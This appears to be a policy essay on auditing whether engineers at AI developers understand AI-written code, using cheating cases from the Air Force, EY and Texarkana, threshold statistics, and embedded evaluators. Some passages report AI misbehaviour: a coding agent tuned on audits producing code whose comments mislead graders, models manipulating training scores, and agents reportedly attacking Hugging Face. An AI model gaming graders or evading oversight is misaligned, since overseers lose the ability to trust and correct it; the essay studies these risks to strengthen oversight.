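Investigators confirmed misconduct by 79 officers at a base with roughly 200 missileers. According to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*, 71 had sent or received test material, three had asked for it without success, and five had known about the cheating and kept quiet. Lowther (2015), who served on the investigating team, writes in *A year later* that those who cheated wanted perfect scores to help their careers and avoid punishment, and that none cheated in order to pass.

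The results of a retest of the whole missile force fit this account. Garamone (2014) reported in *Missileer Retesting Nearly Complete* that 451 of 472 officers had passed, or 95.6%, well within the historical range. The Air Force had already suspended 34 Malmstrom officers, who may not have taken the retest. Still, the result suggests that perfect scores had lost much of their meaning while pass rates had remained roughly accurate, so anyone who monitored only pass rates would have seen nothing unusual.

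A drug investigation exposed the cheating, which the tests had not detected. Investigators found test answers on officers' phones, and some of the messages dated back to November 2011. According to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, the official report said the cheating might otherwise never have come to light. The Air Force asked every crew member at its other missile bases about compromised tests and found no evidence of any. That is weak reassurance, because anyone who had shared answers had a strong reason to deny it.

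The commanders had not known about the answer-sharing, but they contributed to it. The report found that they demanded high scores while tacitly accepting efforts to "take care of" crew members who might fall short. This "blurs the line between acceptable help and unacceptable cheating", investigators wrote in a passage quoted by the Observer-Reporter. Lowther also blames years of staff cuts. Overworked crews made mistakes, and the Air Force responded with tighter inspections, which put more pressure on the same crews. An AI developer could repeat this sequence by responding to an incident with more comprehension tests but no extra time for review.

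### Auditors and teachers

Auditors have cheated on tests too. Ernst & Young (EY), one of the largest audit firms, admitted in 2022 that its staff had cheated on exams they needed to obtain and keep their accounting licences. It agreed to pay $100 million, according to the SEC's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating* (2022). CPA Practice Advisor's *EY Nailed With Record $100 Million Fine From the SEC* (2022) reports that between 2017 and 2021, 49 of EY's audit staff sent or received answers to ethics exams and hundreds more cheated on continuing education courses.

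The reward for cheating was a licence, and presumably the hours saved by not studying. EY had found an earlier cheating scheme, punished people for it and repeatedly warned staff not to cheat again, according to GaNun (2022), but the cheating continued. When the SEC investigated, the firm disclosed some misconduct but gave the impression that it had no current problem. Tonkovic (2022) reports in *Ernst & Young's $100M penalty for ethics exam cheating is largest ever* that EY did not correct this impression even after confirming new cases.

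If a firm hides that a staff member copied answers, all its scores become suspect, not just that person's. An AI regulator that relied on a developer's own test results would therefore need access to the developer's internal investigations as well as its average scores. The EY case is also a reason for caution about proposals to have outside auditors examine AI developers, because the auditors may treat their own training as a formality.

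There are older examples from schools. Around 1970, private contractors in Texarkana gave extra lessons to children who had fallen behind, for fees that depended on how much each pupil's test score improved. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions that would appear in the final test. The contractors replied that their agreed goal was to raise scores on that test, and they had done so. A developer legally required to reach a certain comprehension score could make the same defence.

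Individual teachers have done this too. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography classes answers to the statewide test of basic skills to improve her performance rating.

### What an AI developer could do

An AI developer could game a test of its engineers' understanding by having them study AI-written notes instead of reviewing the code. A coding agent that can write 5,000 changes a week can also write a short briefing note on each one. If a developer has 200 engineers who approve changes, each approves about 25 a week. Reviewing the code at fifteen minutes per change would take each engineer more than six hours, while learning the notes at three minutes each would take 75 minutes. Engineers could approve every change unread, study the notes later that week and explain most of the changes fairly well at an interview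 the next week.

Whether this is gaming depends mainly on when the engineer reads the note. A clear note may help if the engineer reads it before approval, but one that arrives afterwards can't have informed the decision. The examiner should ask for records of when each note was written and opened.

The developer could also keep difficult work out of the sample. An audit that draws from merged changes would miss instructions for AI agents, settings files, data mixtures and contractor-maintained code if the company stored them elsewhere. Twenty changes merged together might count as one. Much of this could happen for ordinary reasons, since researchers like to work where there are fewer rules.

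The best check is for an examiner to pick a recently finished training run, identify every file and setting that affected it, and count how many were on the list used to draw the audit sample. If a fifth were missing, the comprehension score would apply to at most four-fifths of what went into the run.

Simplifying code for the examiner is harder to judge, because simpler code is usually better. It becomes a problem when the complexity has only moved elsewhere. If a change consists of ten clear lines that call a large AI-written component, an engineer could explain all ten lines without knowing what the component does. The examiner should ask about the component too, even if someone else approved it.

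This can happen without anyone at the company intending to deceive. If the company adjusted its coding agent to produce changes that scored well in audits, it would select for code that engineers find easy to explain. Some of that code would be clearer, but some might only have comments and names that suggest a simple, mistaken account of what it does, and a grader who accepted that account would reward it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warned in 2022 that more capable AI systems might also actively manipulate the scores used to train them. The company would be wise to keep audit results out of its agent's training, even though they would be useful there.

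### When studying for the test is learning

Some of this worry is probably misplaced. If fear of an audit makes engineers read every change before approving it, the audit has worked. The Air Force seems to agree. At the briefing where he described the cheating, Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson praised how the Air Force tests aircrews. They openly study a "master question file" of important questions about their aircraft and take a test on it every quarter. He suggested doing the same for missileers.

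This makes sense when the questions cover everything that people must know. If stopping a training run safely involves 40 facts and the test asks about each one, an engineer who has learned all the answers knows those facts, even if the questions were public, but would still need practice.

It makes much less sense when the questions are a small sample. The invented developer's audit samples 60 of about 65,000 AI-made changes each quarter. If engineers can explain 75% of all changes but learn in advance which 60 were drawn, they could study those 60 and score 100%. They would still be able to explain only about 75% of all changes, and the company would have lost its only way of estimating that figure.

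Practising the kinds of questions examiners ask falls somewhere in between. It can teach an engineer to predict how code will handle strange inputs, which is useful, but it can also teach mostly the examiner's habits, such as usually planting a reversed comparison as the defect. In Texarkana, too, people agreed that teaching the actual answers was wrong, but disagreed about whether contractors should be allowed to teach similar questions from other tests.

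A practical way to settle the matter is to see whether the improvement carries over to something that people did not prepare for.

### Remedies

Unseen questions would defeat the methods used at Malmstrom and EY, where people passed answers to each other. Comprehension audits resist this kind of cheating well because each engineer gets a different change, so a colleague's answers are little help. Engineers would still become familiar with the types of question and defect, so examiners would need to keep inventing new ones.

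Examiners can also look for implausibly high scores. For 90% of scores on a 30-question test to be perfect, test-takers would have to know about 99.6% of the material. Examiners would be wise to make the test hard enough that nobody reasonably expects a perfect score, which would also remove some of the pressure that the missileers felt.

Outside examiners are useful because they gain less from a good result. The evaluator in Texarkana, for example, had no pay that depended on the pupils' scores. But outsiders depend on what the company shows them, as the SEC found, and the company often pays them. As part of its settlement, EY had to assess its own ethics training and pay independent consultants to review it. An examiner chosen and paid by the regulator would be freer to report bad news.

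Lowering the stakes may reduce cheating more than extra policing does. The Air Force first began recording only whether crews passed or failed. Later, according to Lowther, it replaced the monthly tests with extra simulator sessions, where crews could make mistakes without losing their jobs. When he returned to the bases after a year, he found them changing quickly but thought the long-term effects were uncertain. An AI developer could let managers see only whether an engineer passed, while the examiner kept the full scores to look for trends. The developer should also watch who gets promoted, because promotions can push people to score above the official standard, which at Malmstrom was 90% throughout.

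The most direct way to measure score inflation is to give a second test with nothing at stake. For example, when a developer starts paying bonuses for good audit results, the examiner could also give engineers different questions whose results never reach their managers.

| Test | Quarter before bonuses | Quarter after |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension audit that counts towards bonuses | 75% | 90% |
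| Second test, with results that only the examiner sees | 70% | 72% |

If the engineers had learned to understand their changes better, the second score should have risen by much more than two points. People may try less hard when nothing depends on a test, but that would lower both results on the second test and would not explain why the score rose so little.

Again, there are too few tests. With 60 of each kind per quarter, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two gains more than a fifth of the time. The examiner would need about 320 of each kind per quarter to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. That many 45-minute interviews would be very expensive. Planting defects in ordinary work is cheaper, so it is the better choice for the second test, and the examiner could compare its trend with a longer run of audit results.

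The second test would stay useful only while nobody had a reason to prepare for it. If a regulator fined companies whenever the two trends diverged, managers would start coaching staff for both tests. The regulator could instead respond to a divergence by sending its own examiners with new questions, and base any penalty on what they found.

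## Turning a measure of understanding into a reported figure or a threshold

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers should understand their own work even when AI does most of it. The paper grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and policymaking. It makes four recommendations, each tied to a stage of AI progress instead of a date.

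| By the time AI agents can | Frontier AI developers should |
|---|---|
| Automate most internal research and engineering | 1. Thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their AI systems and establish that they are safe, even as AI takes over these processes |
| | 2. Have robust tools to detect internal agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs |
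| Dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic capabilities | 3. Rapidly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge or grow through AI-accelerated research |
| | 4. Have enough security to stop people and AI systems from stealing critical AI software |

The safety-critical details in the first recommendation include the training process, the design of safeguards and the experiments that evaluate risk. Developers must know the facts about these and also "fully understand them". Developers also should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems.

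A company reaches the first stage when it would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents in its software research than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. If output is proportional to headcount, this happens once AI more than doubles what people produce. The median estimate in Anthropic's March 2026 staff poll was a fourfold increase, so Anthropic would be below the threshold only if the true figure were less than half that. On that evidence, the first two recommendations probably already apply to Anthropic.

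The paper does not explain how to recognise a breach of its thresholds, which Clymer and colleagues call "communication tools, not triggers for action". The indicators they suggest for the first stage all track automation: the amount of code that agents write, the length of the tasks agents can do, and how helpful technical staff find the agents. They propose no specific metric for the later stage.

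An inspector could make the first recommendation testable by asking the invented developer's staff about model B, which model A is helping to build.

| Safety-critical detail | Question | Sign of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Training process | Which documents did the team remove from the training data, and why? | Nobody can answer without asking an AI system |
| Safeguard design | What would stop A from starting a training run by itself? | The safeguard that staff name does not cover A |
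| Risk experiment | What result would have shown that B was dangerous? | Staff can quote B's score but cannot say what would have counted as a failure |

One bad answer would reveal a gap in one place. The inspector would need a random sample to find out how common such gaps are, and a rule for when the result is too low.

### Limits on models and a minimum for people

The thresholds in developers' safety frameworks concern what AI models can do. Anthropic's 2025 threshold, for example, is for automating an entry-level researcher's job. OpenAI's framework covers cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, which Clymer and colleagues quote, addresses the misuse of models "capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress".

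A threshold for understanding would have to be a minimum rather than an upper limit like those used for capability. Capability usually rises from one model to the next, so a company watches for the moment it crosses the limit. Understanding can fall below the minimum when two engineers resign, then recover after their replacements spend a month studying the code. It is also harder to test repeatedly, because an engineer will remember a question after answering it once, while a company can run the same model on a task a thousand times overnight.

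A capability threshold could determine when a threshold for understanding takes effect. For example, a company could agree that once its models can automate most of its research, its engineers must be able to explain a minimum share of the changes those models make. The audit would show whether the company was meeting that minimum.

### Fewer than 48 out of 60

Suppose the invented developer's rule is that it must act if engineers adequately explain fewer than 48 of the 60 AI-made changes in its quarterly audit. If engineers can explain a share p of all changes, the chance of triggering the rule is:

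P(47 or fewer) = the sum, for k from 0 to 47, of C(60, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁶⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose k changes from 60.

| True share that engineers can explain | Chance of triggering the rule | Chance of escaping it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| 85% | 10.6% | 89.4% |
| 80% | 42.4% | 57.6% |
| 75% | 76.8% | 23.2% |
| 70% | 94.3% | 5.7% |

The rule separates a company at 85% from one at 70% fairly well, but it is not much better than chance for a company at 80%. A company that stayed at 85% all year would also have a 36% chance of at least one false alarm.

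Lowering the limit to 46 would cut false alarms for a company at 85% to 2.9% a quarter, but a company at 70% would avoid having to act 16% of the time. Requiring a second sample works better. If a company must act only when two separate samples of 60 both fall below 48, a company at 85% has to act about 1% of the time and one at 70% avoids it 11% of the time. The extra interviews are needed only if the first sample falls below 48.

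The company must not keep drawing samples until it gets a good one. With ten tries, a company at 70% would have a 44% chance of reaching 48 at least once.

This rule assumes that the developer is doing well enough until a sample suggests otherwise. The FDA's approach to drug labels puts the burden of proof on the company. If an AI developer had to show with 95% confidence that its engineers could explain at least 80% of changes, it would need 55 passes out of 60, and a developer whose engineers could actually explain 85% would reach that only about one time in ten. That standard might be reasonable before an unusually dangerous training run, but as a quarterly rule it would delay nearly every developer.

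### What should happen next, and who should know

Because the first warning will often be false, the initial response should require little work. The examiner would draw the second sample and find out why engineers failed in the first. If the second count is also below 48, the company could require two people to explain every high-risk AI-made change before merging it, while lower-risk work continued as before. For 250 high-risk changes a week, at five minutes per person per change, this would take about 42 hours of staff time a week. Stopping a training run makes sense when the unexplained changes affect that run, but it would be excessive if nine engineers could not explain changes to a billing system.

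The examiner should keep the engineers' names private. Team leads need the results for their own components to fix problems. The board and the regulator need all the results, preferably through the kind of confidential reporting that Chan and colleagues recommend. The public could see the rule, the total and the company's response, but the list of components that nobody understands should stay confidential because it would show an attacker where to hide a malicious change.

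A regulator would also need a way to check the reported figure. Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments interview or survey technical staff to stay aware of risks. The same interviews or surveys could include a few questions about recent changes.

### What a company-wide average hides

Suppose 2% of AI-made changes are to the code that loads training data, and nobody can explain any of those changes. If engineers can explain 87% of all other changes, the company-wide share is still 85%. A random sample of 60 changes would include none from this code 30% of the time. Otherwise it would usually include one or two, alongside seven or eight changes from elsewhere that nobody can explain, and nobody would have much reason to notice them.

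The developer could add a separate rule for its ten most critical components. The examiner would draw three changes from each, and if engineers could explain none of the three, the company would stop changing that component until two people understood it. If engineers could explain 85% of a component's changes, they would miss all three by chance only 0.3% of the time, and the chance of at least one false alarm among ten such components would be about 3%.

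Those 30 extra interviews would reliably find a component that nobody understands, but seven times out of eight they would miss one that people half understand.

### Is human understanding the right target?

Programmers long ago stopped understanding everything their computers do. Someone who writes Python doesn't read the machine code the computer executes, and software has become more useful because people can ignore such details. Chan and colleagues similarly mention that higher-level programming languages let people write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. On this view, a prompt is just the next step up in abstraction, and asking engineers to explain AI-written code is like asking them to read a compiler's output.

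But a compiler translates a program in which somebody has already decided what the software should do. An engineer who asks an AI agent to remove near-duplicate documents may not have decided how similar two documents must be or which copy to keep. The agent then makes those choices, which affect what the next model learns. The compiler argument is a good reason not to make engineers explain every line, but it does little to excuse them from knowing the choices that affect safety, which is all Clymer and colleagues ask.

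A harder challenge is the evidence that AI review sometimes protects people better than their own understanding would. Anthropic says its automated reviewer could have caught bugs introduced by engineers it considers among the best in the world at building such systems. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, partly because people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind. A company that had required people to understand all of that code might still have the errors.

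AI review of more open-ended evidence has a worse record. Three outside researchers investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers acknowledged in their report that the agents they used had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Newer models may do better, but somebody has to know enough to judge whether they do. People who rely on an AI reviewer can stop studying many of the changes it checks, but they need to understand the evidence that the reviewer works.

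The rule could also penalize safe automation. Suppose the invented developer lets its agents make 2,000 more changes a week, all routine updates to software libraries, and nobody studies them. The share of AI-made changes that engineers can explain falls from 85% to 61%, so the rule triggers almost every quarter, although the engineers understand the important code as well as before. A competitor that automates less could pass even if its engineers write dangerous code by hand.

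Drawing all 60 changes from the high-risk group would solve most of this problem. The company would still have to check a few of the exempt changes, because a routine library update can disable something that a safety monitor depends on. It could justify a wider exemption by showing that its automated checks stop planted errors. The rule would still not cover the competitor's handwritten code, but ordinary safety tests can address that gap without measuring who understands AI-made changes.

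Finally, if one company slows down to understand its code and its rivals don't, the least careful company may end up with the most capable models. Clymer and colleagues also expect competition to push companies to hand most of their software research to agents. This is a powerful argument against a rule that would stop one company's research for months, but a weaker one against a rule that, after two bad samples, takes 42 hours of staff time a week, especially for a company that merges thousands of changes in that week. Still, a voluntary rule could easily weaken as each company decided for itself what counts as an adequate explanation. Something similar has already happened with outside evaluators.

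### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outsiders "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the evaluation group Apollo Research argues for embedding evaluators because testing a finished model can miss risks that arise during internal use, and because many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model.

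Such evaluators could be good examiners for a comprehension audit because they would be on site, could read the code and would not report to the engineers' managers. Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in giving them access. On 15 October, it announced that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems broadly similar to what its own risk assessment teams have (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions. METR can also publicly describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removal (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*).

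Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states the aim of closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. A comprehension audit concerns a different gap, between what the company understands and how its systems work. If nobody at Anthropic could explain a piece of training code, METR could know everything Anthropic knew about it and still be unable to explain it.

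OpenAI announced its first four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In the post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promises access to some of the resources its researchers use, including source code and discussions with engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms do not meet Altman's September promise. OpenAI replied to critics that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

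The differences would affect an audit at every stage.

| What an examiner needs | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to question any engineer | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves staff in advance, and Apollo can ask for others |
| Access to the work | Broadly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and records |
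| Freedom to publish | No prior approval, limited redactions | What employees say in discussions needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |

A random audit is impossible if the company decides whom the examiner may question. If OpenAI approved 20 engineers out of 200, the score would describe only those 20. The rule on publication would be just as damaging, because an explanation score comes from conversations with employees. OpenAI could decline to confirm a result of 40 out of 60, and Apollo might then be able to report only that OpenAI had declined. Results from planted errors would be easier to establish independently.

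Engineers must also feel free to admit that they don't understand something. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

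Independence is a concern at Anthropic too. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies already had a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

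The 60 interviews in a comprehension audit and their preparation would take two raters about 330 hours a quarter, or roughly a tenth of a six-person team's working time. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. He is probably right about auditing the whole company, but a comprehension audit is a much smaller job.

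None of the announced assessments at OpenAI is designed to test what its staff understand. Apollo will study whether models try to subvert human control, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will review tests of model behaviour, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings. METR has previously used interviews with key Anthropic employees as evidence about the company's models and risks, but not to grade the employees' knowledge.

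Transluce's six-week pilot was due to begin in early December, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027. They have not settled the details, so they could still agree to let the assessors pick ten recent changes to OpenAI's alignment tests at random, ask whoever approved each change to explain it, and publish how many could.
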